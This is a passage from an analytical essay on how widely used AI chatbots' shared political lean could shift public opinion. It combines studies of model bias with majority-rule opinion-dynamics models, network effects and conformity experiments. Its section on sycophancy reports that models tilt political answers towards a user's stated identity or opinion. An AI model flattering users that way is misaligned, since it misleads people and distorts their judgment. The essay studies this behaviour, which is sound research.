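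*IssueBench* (2025) is closer to ordinary use than a quiz, because it had eight models write texts about 212 issues in response to a thousand different kinds of request. The models behaved very similarly. The largest average gap between any two was 0.02, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). On 17 of 20 issues with matching data on American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and on ten they were more extreme than either party's voters. For instance, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, but the share of texts against it was about 50 percentage points higher than the share in favour.

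Those models date from 2024, but a later Washington Post test, described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of cases and presented both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI, gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model tested, but it still gave more left-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

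The lean also appears outside the United States. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real parliamentary votes and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a bias against right-conservative parties. In Osman, Kutlu and colleagues' *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), models from several countries reacted to politicians' social media posts. Most favoured Democrats' posts over Republicans', and posts by Russia's opposition over those by its ruling party. But many reactions changed with the form of the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts, consistently opposed 2%, and took no clear stance on the rest.

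### Similar answers from separate companies

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, measured how closely assistants agree across issues. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, they had six models write Swedish texts about 107 policy proposals and scored each model's average position from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour). Five of the models had average correlations with the others of between 0.77 and 0.82, while Grok's was 0.63.

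Some of this agreement probably comes from the wording. The "neutral" requests asked for texts such as an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a case in favour, and no model mostly opposed any proposal. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. An assistant that backs whatever the user asks about does not push the public consistently towards either side.

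Models also resemble each other outside politics. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so consulting several assistants may protect users less than they expect.

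Errors overlap much less in some subjects. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 52 models on 130 graduate-level science questions and found none that all of them got wrong. Similar wording can also make models look more alike than they are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalysed the responses and found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. It also found that 20–32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still passed the original paper's similarity threshold.

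When a public is close to evenly split, the effect of assistants depends on whether they agree on the questions that divide people. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. The other 21 were mostly classic disputes, such as whether to torture someone to find a ticking bomb. This suggests a weaker common push on contested moral questions, but models do seem to share a lean on political issues. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote matched texts for and against 14 political topics, and another model judged whether each pair was even-handed. It rated 14.5% of pairs as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction for all 11 models.

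### Differences between assistants, tasks and languages

John Burn-Murdoch's 2026 analysis for the Financial Times suggests that assistants can moderate opinion while still pushing it in different directions. Across 61 policy questions, chatbots drew users away from the extremes, with Grok moving them towards the centre-right and the others towards the centre-left. In the majority model, only changes of side count, so someone who moves from the far left to the centre-left adds nothing to the push, which comes mainly from people who were already close to the middle.

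In the Swedish results, Grok favoured requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, with a score of +1.2, while the other five models averaged about zero. It also opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported. ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine for Grok. If balanced texts rarely change anyone's opinion, ChatGPT pushes opinion less than its number of users suggests. All six models scored closest to the Social Democrats, but Bruinsma and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between any model's distances from the different parties, and Grok was practically as close to the conservative Moderates.

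On some issues, the direction of a model's bias depends on the country where it was developed. In *IssueBench*, the Chinese model Qwen often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the American models were critical. The direction can also depend on the task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles to summarise. Most models over-represented right-leaning content, although the smaller Qwen models favoured the left.

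Danish researchers found a similar contrast. Every chatbot they tested placed itself at the political centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). But when asked to recommend parties to fictitious voters, chatbots most often named the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance.

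Language makes a larger difference than the choice of assistant. Amayuelas and colleagues also had each model write neutral texts in 16 languages and measured where these fell between its own texts for and against the same topic. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned one way on every topic, but the pattern was similar across models, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. The wording of the translations may explain part of this pattern, because all the models received the same translated phrases.

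For the majority model, this implies that assistants may push two countries in different directions while pushing everyone within each country in much the same direction. The language effect doesn't make assistants push people in different directions within a country where nearly everybody uses the same language, but it could in multilingual countries such as Belgium or Switzerland.

In that experiment, 88% of the variation came from different requests within the same language, topic and model. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that eight models leaned mostly left on average, but that their measured positions likewise depended heavily on the instructions, the language and the answer format. If the way people phrase a question is unrelated to their politics, these differences largely cancel out in a big population and leave the average lean. But if supporters of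 A phrase their questions in ways that favour A, the assistant will tend to repeat their own opinion back to them.

### Assistants that adapt to the user

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this by adding one sentence in which the person asking identified as a conservative Republican. On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, and all six models moved to the right of centre. Identifying as a progressive Democrat raised the share only to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this smaller shift mainly to the models already leaning left, which leaves them little room to move further left. Even when the person gave no identity, the models predicted 75% of the time that the person wanted the Democratic answer.

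Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas. They gave the models a description of the user's political type, the user's opinion on the issue, or both. Each kind of information shifted the models' answers, but the models most affected by opinion were not necessarily those most affected by identity. Giving both usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

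Personalisation may strengthen this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. In the debate experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a chatbot with access to participants' backgrounds and earlier opinions moved its position by 1.48 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.19 for the ordinary version. Participants who used the personalised version changed their own opinions by 0.93 points, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary version, a difference well within the range of chance. People can also ask for the case they want. In the Swedish study, between 83% and 93% of texts supported a proposal when the request described it as a good idea, and at least 97% opposed it when the request called it a bad one.

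### Divided, agreeing and contradicting assistants

One equation covers all these cases. As before, assistants set a person's opinion with probability h per round. Let u be the chance that they set it to A if the person already held A, and v the chance that they set it to A if the person held B. Among the people reached, A's share is then up + v(1 − p). Rewriting this in terms of the lead m and adding discussion and contrarians gives, as a derivation,

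m' = h(u + v − 1) + h(u − v)m + (1 − h)(1 − 2c)(3m − m³)/2

The first term is the net tilt, which pushes the population towards A or B whatever its current state. The second depends on the existing lead and favours neither side. When every assistant always pushes towards A, u and v are both 1, and the equation is the same as before.

**Divided assistants.** Suppose a share s of the push favours A and the rest favours B, whatever the user thinks. Then u and v both equal s, and the net tilt is h(2s − 1). For example, a 5% push split 60/40 leaves a 1% tilt towards A. The other 4% sends equal numbers of people to each side, like a fair coin toss, and has the same effect as about 2% extra contrarians.

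The cancelled part of the push still weakens an established majority for B. With 10% contrarians, a one-sided push must exceed 3.8% to overturn that majority. If two competing assistants split the push 60/40, the total must be larger, about 9%, but the net tilt can be smaller, at 1.8%.

**Agreeing assistants.** If assistants always return the user's own opinion, u is 1 and v is 0. The net tilt is zero. Writing F(p) for A's share after discussion and contrarian behaviour, the change in one round becomes

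p' − p = (1 − h)[F(p) − p]

This is zero at the same values of p as before, so every attractor and tipping point stays where it was, but opinion shifts more slowly. Without contrarians, a side that starts with 45% falls below 1% after eight rounds. If assistants kept half of all people at their previous opinion in each round, it would take 16 rounds.

The result holds even if the same people use the assistant each time. These regular users would switch less often in both directions, by the same factor, so their balance between A and B would not change. The result would be different if the assistant's agreement made some people impossible to outvote, because they would then act as committed supporters of whichever side they started on. However, in the experiments on confidence, chatbots that argued for what people already believed did not make them more confident.

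**Balancing assistants.** An assistant that sends people to either side at random, with u and v both equal to one half, favours an even split. With 10% contrarians, a random push of one sixth (16.7%) per round is enough to make 50–50 the only attractor. If the assistant instead always converts people to the opposite view, with u equal to 0 and v equal to 1, a push of about 9% is enough. The covert chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues argued against each user's opinion, so if every user had received the same treatment, it would have pulled the population towards an even split instead of towards one side.

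The table compares these assistants for a push of 5% with 10% contrarians:

| What the assistants do | Net tilt | Tipping point | Outcome from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour A | 5% | None | A has 87% |
| Favour A 60% of the time | 1% | 46.4% | A has 82% |
| Favour each side half the time | 0 | 50% | 80–20, winner by chance |
| Agree with the user | 0 | 50% | 85–15, winner by chance |
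| Contradict the user | 0 | 50% | 74–26, winner by chance |

Real assistants combine several of these behaviours. As a rough illustration, we can take the Democratic position as A and use the shares of Democratic-leaning answers from Törnberg and Schimmel as the probabilities in the equation. If nobody reveals their politics, the midpoint of their range gives u = v = 0.735 and a net tilt of 0.47h. If everyone reveals their politics, u is about 0.89 and v about 0.29, so the net tilt falls to about 0.18h. The assistants would still favour Democrats, but by less than half as much. With h at its high estimate of 1%, this smaller tilt would be about 0.18% per round.

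An answer that resembles a party's position may not change the user's opinion, and few people tell an assistant which party they support. But the calculation gives an idea of how much the push could weaken as assistants remember more about their users.

### Who uses which assistant

In the same equation, the net tilt depends on who chooses which product. If supporters of A used an assistant that favoured A, and supporters of B used one that favoured B, the two products together would behave like a single assistant that agreed with everyone, and the net tilt would disappear. If people chose between them without regard to politics, the net tilt would depend on how many used each. For example, if Grok accounted for a tenth of political conversations and always pushed against all the others, the net tilt would be 0.8h. At a quarter, it would be 0.5h.

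Grok does not always oppose the others, so it probably cancels less of their push than this. The Washington Post results for Arya suggest that people who choose a product for its conservative branding may still receive mostly left-leaning answers. If so, people who choose assistants by brand are pushed in different directions less than the brands' reputations suggest.

Bruinsma and colleagues note that generative AI has spread especially among young and first-time voters in Sweden, who are also more likely to change parties between elections. If these voters are easier to persuade, the assistants' push on opinion is larger than an average over all adults would suggest. A bias shared by the assistants young people use would still reach everyone else through discussion.

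### Why the common part matters most

In a large, evenly divided country with 10% contrarians, a push of 0.1% that always favours A almost certainly decides which side wins. A push fifty times as large but split equally between the sides only reduces the eventual majority from 85% to 80%, and leaves the winner to chance. We therefore can't predict much about the outcome from the average strength of assistants' biases unless we also know how far they favour the same side.

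We can estimate how much of the bias survives when people use several assistants. Suppose all of them push equally hard, but each one's direction varies from issue to issue. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two of them across issues, and H the sum of the squares of their market shares, a standard measure of concentration. As a derivation, the typical net push, meaning its root mean square across issues, is

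h√(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)

With five equally popular and independent assistants, ρ is 0 and H is 0.2, so the biases cancel only about half of the push, leaving a typical net push of 0.45h. With a correlation of 0.8, close to the Swedish figures, the typical net push is 0.92h, and even an unlimited number of assistants would only reduce it to 0.89h. The values of 0.92h and 0.89h are probably somewhat too high for political direction, since some of the Swedish correlation comes from the models' tendency to support whatever proposal they write about.

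**Market concentration** raises H. If the five assistants were independent but one had 60% of users and the others 10% each, the typical net push would rise from 0.45h to 0.63h. At a correlation of 0.8, the same change would make little difference, because their biases would already be similar.

**Shared training data** raises ρ. The Decoder suggests that Grok still leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which suggests that competition to build better models will not by itself make their biases more diverse. Web searches may add some variety on current events. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced what five models read about the 2026 Senate races and found, for example, that Grok favoured the New York Times while Claude relied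 on Wikipedia.

**A provider's instructions** can change an assistant's lean for all its users at once. Fu and colleagues found that giving a model a political persona in its instructions mainly shifted its default position and had less effect on how far it adapted to users. The change may be hard to control. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times test which found that, by July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions but to the left on about a third. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably in response to the shift in American politics.

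A more popular assistant could change the outcome with a sma 
ll bias. Suppose all assistants are neutral, 10% of people are contrarians and A has 49% support, so that its support is falling towards 15%. A provider with 60% of users then changes its instructions, and its assistant now favours A strongly enough to set 1% of its users' opinions per round. The net tilt is 0.6%, which moves the tipping point from 50% to 48.4%. A's 49% is now above the tipping point, so its support rises towards 86% instead. To return the tipping point to 50%, the assistants that serve the other 40% of users would have to favour B strongly enough to set 1.5% of their users' opinions per round.

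## What changes when people talk within social networks instead of at random?

All the calculations so far assume that people regroup at random after each round. In reality, people keep discussing politics with the same few others, many of whom already agree with them because of homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. These lasting ties can preserve local majorities that random mixing would dissolve. Depending on the network, they can block the effect of a small shared bias, delay it or strengthen it.

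### Two circles of friends

Suppose ten people form two circles of five. Each person knows the other four in their circle and one person in the other circle. In each round, everyone adopts the opinion that most of their five contacts hold. If everyone in the first circle starts with opinion A and everyone in the second starts with B, nobody ever changes their mind, because four of each person's five contacts already agree with them.

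If an assistant also sets each person's opinion to A with a probability of 1% per round, a single convert doesn't change the B circle. The convert's friends still have three contacts with B and two with A, and the convert returns to B in the next round. But if two members switch in the same round, the other three have three contacts with A, and two rounds later everyone in the circle holds A. From these numbers, the chance of two or more members switching at once works out to about 0.1% per round, so the circle keeps opinion B for about 1,000 rounds on average. In circles of eleven, five members would have to switch at once, which takes more than 20 million rounds on average.

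Lambiotte, Ausloos and Hołyst studied a similar arrangement in *Majority Model on a network with communities*, where the clusters share some members. Groups of three contacts adopt their majority view. In their illustration, two clusters of 20 share four people and start with opposite opinions. They stay opposed for a while, until chance brings everyone to the same side. Larger clusters take longer to agree, and in very large ones the disagreement lasts indefinitely if they share less than about 35% of their members. When they share a fifth, the paper's formula implies that about 96% of people only in the first cluster hold A, compared with 4% of those only in the second, while the shared members are evenly divided.

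### How many outside contacts end the disagreement

Communities can also be linked by friendships instead of shared members. In *Coexistence of opposite opinions in a network with communities*, Lambiotte and Ausloos modeled two communities of equal size, where people are less likely to know someone from the other community than someone from their own. Opposite majorities can last if a tie between communities is less than about 15% as likely as a tie within one. Just below that threshold, about 85% of each community still holds its own majority's opinion, while just above it, one opinion takes over both communities.

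*Phase Transitions of Best-of-Two and Best-of-Three on Stochastic Block Models* (Shimizu and Shiraga, 2019) proves a similar result for people who each consult three random contacts. The threshold is one contact in the other community for every seven in a person's own. Below it, agreement from some starting arrangements takes a time that grows exponentially with the population. Above it, any clear overall lead brings everyone to one opinion within very few rounds. *Dynamics of Majority Rule on Hypergraphs* (2021) reports the same kind of transition in a network built from discussion groups.

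Contrarians make it harder for communities to stay opposed. Let r be the likelihood of a cross-community tie relative to one within a community. If the communities have leads of m and −m, the lead among a person's contacts is only y = m(1 − r)/(1 + r), because some of them are on the other side. Discussion and contrarian behaviour turn this into (1 − 2c)(3y − y³)/2, where c is the contrarian share. The disagreement is stable only if a small shift of both communities in the same direction dies away. As a derivation, this requires

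r < (1 − 6c)/(7 − 6c)

Shimizu and Shiraga found that, without contrarians, two communities can keep opposite majorities only if the ratio of outside to inside contacts is below one seventh. With 10% contrarians, the limit falls to one sixteenth, so one outside contact in seventeen is enough to end the disagreement. Lambiotte and Ausloos found the same tendency when people sometimes chose at random. With cross-community ties 5% as likely as internal ones, opposite majorities disappeared once about 48% of updates were random, while a common majority survived up to 60%.

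These thresholds come from artificial networks. *A Majority-Vote Model On Multiplex Networks with Community Structure* (2022) notes that people tend to have more ties within their own community, but that doesn't tell us whether fewer than one in eight of their political conversations cross the divide. The model also counts only contacts whose opinions people take into account. If someone argues with a political opponent every week but never gives way, that opponent doesn't count as an outside contact.

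### Keeping the same contrarians and the same contacts

Random mixing assumes that people meet new partners every round and that a person's behaviour in one round is unrelated to their behaviour in the next. In *Simulation of Galam's contrarian opinions on percolative lattices*, Stauffer and Sá Martins first changed only the second assumption. They simulated 10,000 people in random groups of three. When they chose new contrarians for every discussion, the majority disappeared at a contrarian share of 17%, as in Galam's equation. When the same people remained contrarians throughout, it disappeared only at about 39%, close to the 37.5% derived earlier for permanent contrarians.

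In another version of the model, people wandered on a square grid and carried their opinions with them. Everyone in a connected cluster adopted its majority view, except for the permanent contrarians. When people occupied only a quarter of the sites, most clusters were small and even a few contrarians prevented a lasting majority. When people occupied half the sites, one opinion could dominate. Without contrarians, the population always became unanimous, but this took about 225 rounds on a grid with 11 sites per side and about 27,000 on one with 71. Population size hardly matters under random mixing, but slow movement between local groups can greatly delay agreement.

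The effect of a shared bias also depended on how densely people were spread. In one set of runs, 90% of people started with one opinion, a fifth were contrarians, and evenly split clusters always chose the other opinion. The bias overturned the majority when people were thinly spread, but not when they were dense enough to form one cluster across the whole grid, because such a cluster is rarely tied.

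Muslim (2026), in *Topology-dependent criticality in triplet majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal on quenched networks*, tested what happens when the contacts are permanent. One person and two of their contacts form a group. A divided group adopts its majority view, while a unanimous group reverses its opinion with a fixed probability. In the networks that Muslim compared with random mixing, people had about eight contacts each:

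| Network | Reversal rate that dissolves the majority |
|---|---|
| Random mixing | 33% |
| Everyone has eight random contacts | 22% |
| Random ties, number of contacts varies | 21% |
| A few people have very many contacts | 20% |
| Mostly neighbours who know each other | 9% |

Friends who influence each other come to agree, so a network contains more unanimous groups than random mixing would produce from the same overall split. In Muslim's model, reversals happen only in unanimous groups, and majority rule changes fewer opinions because fewer groups are divided. When Muslim rewired more of the ties in the last network at random, fewer of people's contacts knew each other and the majority became more robust.

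Reversing whole groups exaggerates this effect, since individual contrarians would also defect from divided groups. Still, the result suggests that the one-sixth threshold for contrarians may be too high for people who keep the same few contacts. Communities alone don't seem to lower such a threshold. In the networks of Lambiotte and Ausloos, where people had at least 50 contacts, dividing the population in two did not change the amount of randomness that dissolved a common majority. The lower threshold seems to come from having few contacts who mostly know each other.

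### Opposing regions on a grid

In his 2024 paper on symmetry breaking, Galam simulated 900 people on a 30-by-30 grid, where each person adopts the opinion that most of their four nearest neighbours hold. Opinions started evenly split. Some runs ended in unanimity, while others ended with two opposing regions that never changed. Such regions are stable when the boundary between them is straight, because everyone along it has three neighbours on their own side and one on the other.

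The winner depended on details that the randomly mixed model leaves out, such as the order in which people updated their opinions. From one starting arrangement, B won when people updated in random order, but A won when they took turns in a fixed sequence. When everyone updated at once, the population soon got stuck alternating between two patterns. In one run, A led for nearly 500 steps before everyone ended up with B.

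Starting with a small majority also did little to help an opinion win. In four runs, A started with 52% or 53%, and B took over in three of them. In a randomly mixed population of 900, Krapivsky and Redner's formula gives a side with 52% about an 88% chance of winning, and one with 53% about 96%. Four runs are too few to estimate the odds on a grid, but they show that supporters' positions can matter more than a small difference in their number.

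Galam argues that social media echo chambers form when people who start with different opinions influence each other until their network agrees, with separate networks settling on different opinions by chance. He presents this as refuting the usual explanation, that people seek out others who already agree with them. The simulations show that influence alone is enough to produce echo chambers. They can't show that seeking out like-minded people is unimportant, because nobody on the grid can choose new neighbours.

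In his 2025 paper, Galam gave a few people a bias strong enough to fix their opinion. Without such people, one evenly split population became unanimous for B. When he fixed one person to A and another to B, a small A region survived. When he swapped the opinions of two such people, A took over the grid. The two biases cancelled out in both cases, so the different outcomes came only from where those people were placed.

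Other runs started with everyone holding B except a minority fixed to A. When 9% of the population, in random positions, were fixed to A, everyone else eventually joined them, but 8% was not enough. When people meet in random groups of three instead, the threshold is 17.2%. A grid probably lowers it because chance places some committed people close together, and anyone with two of them among four neighbours starts with an even split between A and B. When Galam chose the positions himself, A ended with 116 supporters out of 900 when 30 people were fixed, and 530 when 31 were.

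He calls the sensitive positions "tipping sites" and warns that a few well-placed interventions could redirect a debate. But these sites look no different from other positions, and which positions are sensitive depends on how people update. In one example, six fixed people gave A a huge majority when updates were random but not when they followed a fixed sequence. To exploit these sites, someone would need to know the whole network, everyone's opinion and the order in which people will talk. A widely used assistant applies the same bias everywhere, so its influence doesn't depend on anyone having this information.

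### Why more contacts can mean a longer wait

In *Biased Opinion Dynamics* (2020), Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues analysed a shared push towards A on networks of any shape. In their model, everyone starts with B. At each step, one random person adopts A with a fixed probability (corresponding to h) and otherwise follows the majority of all their contacts. If this probability is below one half, the expected time until everyone holds A grows at least exponentially with the smallest number of contacts anyone has.

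The reason is the same as in the two circles. Discussion always returns people to B until someone has at least half of their contacts on A's side. The assistant must therefore convert many of one person's contacts at nearly the same time, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of contacts. A push above one half creates such local majorities by itself.

The guarantee is weak for ordinary numbers of friends. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prove a minimum expected wait of

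e^(ε²Δ/6)/(6N)

single-person updates, where Δ is the smallest number of contacts, N is the population size and h = (1 − ε)/2. For a push of 1% in a population of ten million, this exceeds one round of N updates only if everyone has at least about 213 contacts. The actual wait could be much longer than this minimum, as it is in the circles of eleven, but the theorem doesn't establish that a country whose citizens each discuss politics with five people would resist.

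A ring, where everyone has two neighbours, behaves very differently. A person whose neighbours disagree chooses at random. Where a stretch of A's meets a stretch of B's, the people on either side are equally likely to switch, so discussion favours neither opinion on average. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prove that this holds for every arrangement on the ring, and therefore only the push changes the totals on average. With a push of 1%, A reaches half the population after about 69 rounds, as it would in the voter model.

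The ring counts as fast in the proof because the number of updates needed to reach unanimity grows only slightly faster than the population. But for ten million people and a push of 1%, the proof guarantees near-certain unanimity only after about 3,200 rounds, or about 60 years of weekly discussions.

In the voter model, the same guarantee holds on every network. If everyone has 100 contacts, each contact of a lone convert copies them only one time in 100, but 100 people might do so. On average, the convert gains one follower however many contacts people have. Under majority rule, all 100 would ignore the convert. Dense ties therefore protect an existing opinion only if people wait for a local majority before they change their minds.

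### When clustering helps the push

Van Santen, Ryckebusch and Rocha (2024), in *Social clustering reinforces external influence on the majority opinion model*, found that close-knit groups of friends can also strengthen an outside influence. They simulated 1,000 people with about ten contacts each and an outside source that favours A. The source gained most in networks where people's friends often knew each other, and the whole population adopted A only in those networks. It gained least where a few people had very many contacts. When the researchers made friends more likely to know each other, a weaker influence was enough to give A a large majority.

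In one version of the model, the source also discourages its supporters from switching. If people give equal weight to the source and their contacts, a supporter of A considers switching only when the share of contacts holding B exceeds the strength of the source, measured from 0 to 1. This share is often too small in a tight cluster of converts, because they reinforce each other. It also rarely gets large enough for a person with very many contacts.

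In *Importance of initial conditions in the polarization of complex networks* (2018), highly connected people moved a majority-rule network towards consensus, while communities made it more polarised. That study had no outside source favouring one side. Highly connected people may therefore help a population agree while making its choice harder to influence from outside.

In a second version of the model by Van Santen and colleagues, the source influences only people who hold B, and the more they listen to it, the less they listen to their friends. Surprisingly, B won when these people trusted the source but it argued only weakly for A. They partly ignored friends who held A, while A's supporters still responded fully to friends who held B. An assistant that replaced conversations with friends could in principle harm the side it favours in the same way.

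Despite the paper's title, a person's chance of switching is proportional to the share of their contacts who disagree, apart from the effect of the source. This is closer to the voter model than to majority rule, so a few converts can spread A without first forming a local majority. The result is therefore compatible with the exponential delays that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues found. Clustering protects whichever opinion a group already holds, so it helps the assistant's opinion only if the assistant can persuade enough of the group.

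### A push that reaches every community

Ordinary persuasion spreads from one community to another through the few people who link them, but a widely used assistant can influence both communities directly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) considers another route, in which AI edits the messages people exchange. If everyone in every community starts with opinion B, the boundaries between communities make little difference. In well-connected networks, the one-ninth threshold of Cruciani and colleagues applies with or without communities.

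Boundaries matter when the communities already disagree. Suppose one has a majority for A and an equally large one has a majority for B, and an assistant pushes everyone towards A. Solving the equations for both communities together gives, as a derivation, the push needed to win over the second:

| Cross-community ties, relative to internal ties | No contrarians | 10% contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 3.8% |
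| 5% as likely | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% as likely | 2.5% | Disagreement cannot last |
| 15% as likely | Disagreement cannot last | Disagreement cannot last |

Where the disagreement between communities cannot last and the two sides are equally strong, chance would decide the winner, but even a small push from the assistant can change the outcome. Where it can last, the community that holds A helps the assistant, because members of the other community continually encounter A through their contacts there. With 10% contrarians and cross-community ties 5% as likely as internal ones, a push of 1%, the high estimate, would bring both communities to A, but the central estimate of 0.1% would not.

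Very small communities weaken a push in another way. Suppose ten million people live in isolated communities of 1,000, each of which starts evenly split and has no contrarians. If we apply the earlier formula for chance to each community separately, a push of 0.1% gives A only a 53% chance of winning each one, so A would win slightly more than half the communities instead of the whole country. In isolated communities of a million, the same push would give A a more than 99% chance of winning each one.

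Of these network features, only separation between communities can, in practice, keep a population from reaching a single view indefinitely. Having many contacts, or exchanging opinions only locally, mostly delays the change. Tight circles help the opinion an assistant favours once it holds local majorities, and a modest number of ties between opposing communities helps it even more. But separation offers less protection against an assistant than against a rumour or a campaigner, because a community that talks to nobody outside can still consult the same assistant as everyone else.

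## Do real people and elections behave as the model says?

In the majority model, everyone who is outvoted switches to the majority's opinion, except the contrarians. In experiments, most people who learn that others disagree keep their opinion, and few react against the group unless they gain something by standing out. Elections are sometimes almost tied, but results overall do not fit a public that contrarians have brought to a 50–50 split.

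### How often people give way

In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues asked 59 people 15 factual questions with numerical answers. Participants then saw another participant's answer and confidence level, and could revise their own answer. In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* (2015), Chacoma and Zanette ran a similar experiment with 85 Argentine students and 20 questions. For half the questions, they presented the answer they showed participants as the average of a group.

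| Experiment | Answer shown | Kept own answer | Compromised | Adopted the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moussaïd and colleagues | One person's | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Chacoma and Zanette | One person's | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Chacoma and Zanette | A group's average | 53% | 38% | 9% |

On a yes-or-no issue, a compromise changes someone's side only if it moves them past the midpoint, so the last column gives a minimum for how often people would change sides. Even so, these figures are far from the model's rule. People also adopted a group's average outright less often than a single person's answer. In both experiments, whether people gave way depended strongly on how confident they were relative to the other person, whereas in the model everyone is equally sure.

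Political opinions can move more under group pressure. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) seated each of 202 Swiss participants, mostly students, with five actors who all gave the same answers aloud. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said no. Across five political questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. If each person either follows the group or answers as they would alone, that difference equals the share who follow, so about 38% followed a unanimous majority of five. Some of them may have changed only their public answers, and Franzen and Mader note that participants may rarely have thought about these questions before.

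Conversation had a similar effect in Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018), which used a real local controversy. Franzen and Mader report that 38% of participants changed their opinion after a 30- to 45-minute group discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read opposing information. The experiment had just 58 participants.

People who keep their opinion slow the model down without changing where it ends up, just as assistants that agree with their users do. If a share f of people follow their group's majority in each round and there are no contrarians, each round multiplies a small lead by 1 + f/2. If f is 38%, that factor is 1.19, compared with 1.5 when everyone follows the majority, and a side that starts with 45% falls below 1% after 20 rounds instead of eight.

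Discussion amplifies a lead only if a majority's influence is more than proportional to its size. Starnini and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute among psychologists about whether it is. Some experiments suggest that each additional person adds less influence than the one before, while others suggest that people follow majorities disproportionately. One analysis found disproportionate conformity but could barely distinguish it from simple copying. Outside the laboratory, an experiment with automated Twitter accounts found that a threshold model explained people's adoption of hashtags better than a model in which each exposure acts independently. This favours something like majority rule, though adopting a hashtag takes almost no effort.

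The psychologist Solomon Asch, whose line-judging experiments Franzen and Mader repeated, found that a single dissenter greatly weakens a majority's influence. In groups of three, an outvoted person always faces two people who agree with each other, so this matters little. In groups of five, an outvoted person may have an ally, which makes the model's stronger amplification in larger groups less plausible.

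### How many people are contrarians?

The threshold of one sixth assumes that everyone except the contrarians follows the group. If a share s of people keep their opinion whatever the group thinks, contrarians need to be only a sixth of the others to bring the population to an even split. As a derivation, the critical share of the whole population is

c = (1 − s)/6

With the rates of keeping in the table, the threshold is between 6.5% and 8%. Chacoma and Zanette found that participants moved away from the answer they saw, or moved past it, in only 3.9% of cases, which is below even the lower threshold. But people have little reason to be contrary about a factual question when they are unsure of the answer.

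*Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2023) came closer to the model, with groups of three and choices between two options. The 396 German students in the study answered factual questions and chose between paintings. The researchers predicted what each person would choose alone by assuming that someone who prefers painting X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. They then showed the person what the other two group members had chosen between X and Z.

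When the other two group members disagreed with each other, participants departed from the predicted choice about 27% of the time. This rate measures inconsistency, since they had no majority to follow or oppose. Without rewards or penalties for standing out, participants departed from the prediction less often when both of the others agreed with it, so on average they leaned towards the majority.

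The pattern changed when an evaluator could give one group member a 10-euro bonus. In this condition, Dvorak and colleagues identified a type of participant who tended to move away from the majority. This type made up 15% to 51% of participants, depending on the task and the evaluator's incentives, and was most common when the researchers had trained and paid evaluators to pick the odd one out. The type disappeared when the evaluator could instead impose a 10-euro penalty. These percentages are not direct estimates of c, because people of this type do not oppose every majority. But they suggest that the contrarian share depends on what people can gain from being different, and could fall on either side of the threshold.

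Inconsistent choices also complicate the comparison, because in the model, people who choose at random have the same effect as contrarians. The 27% may include errors in predicting what people would have chosen alone, but inconsistency and contrariness together could still exceed one sixth. None of these experiments measured inconsistency or contrariness in an electorate.

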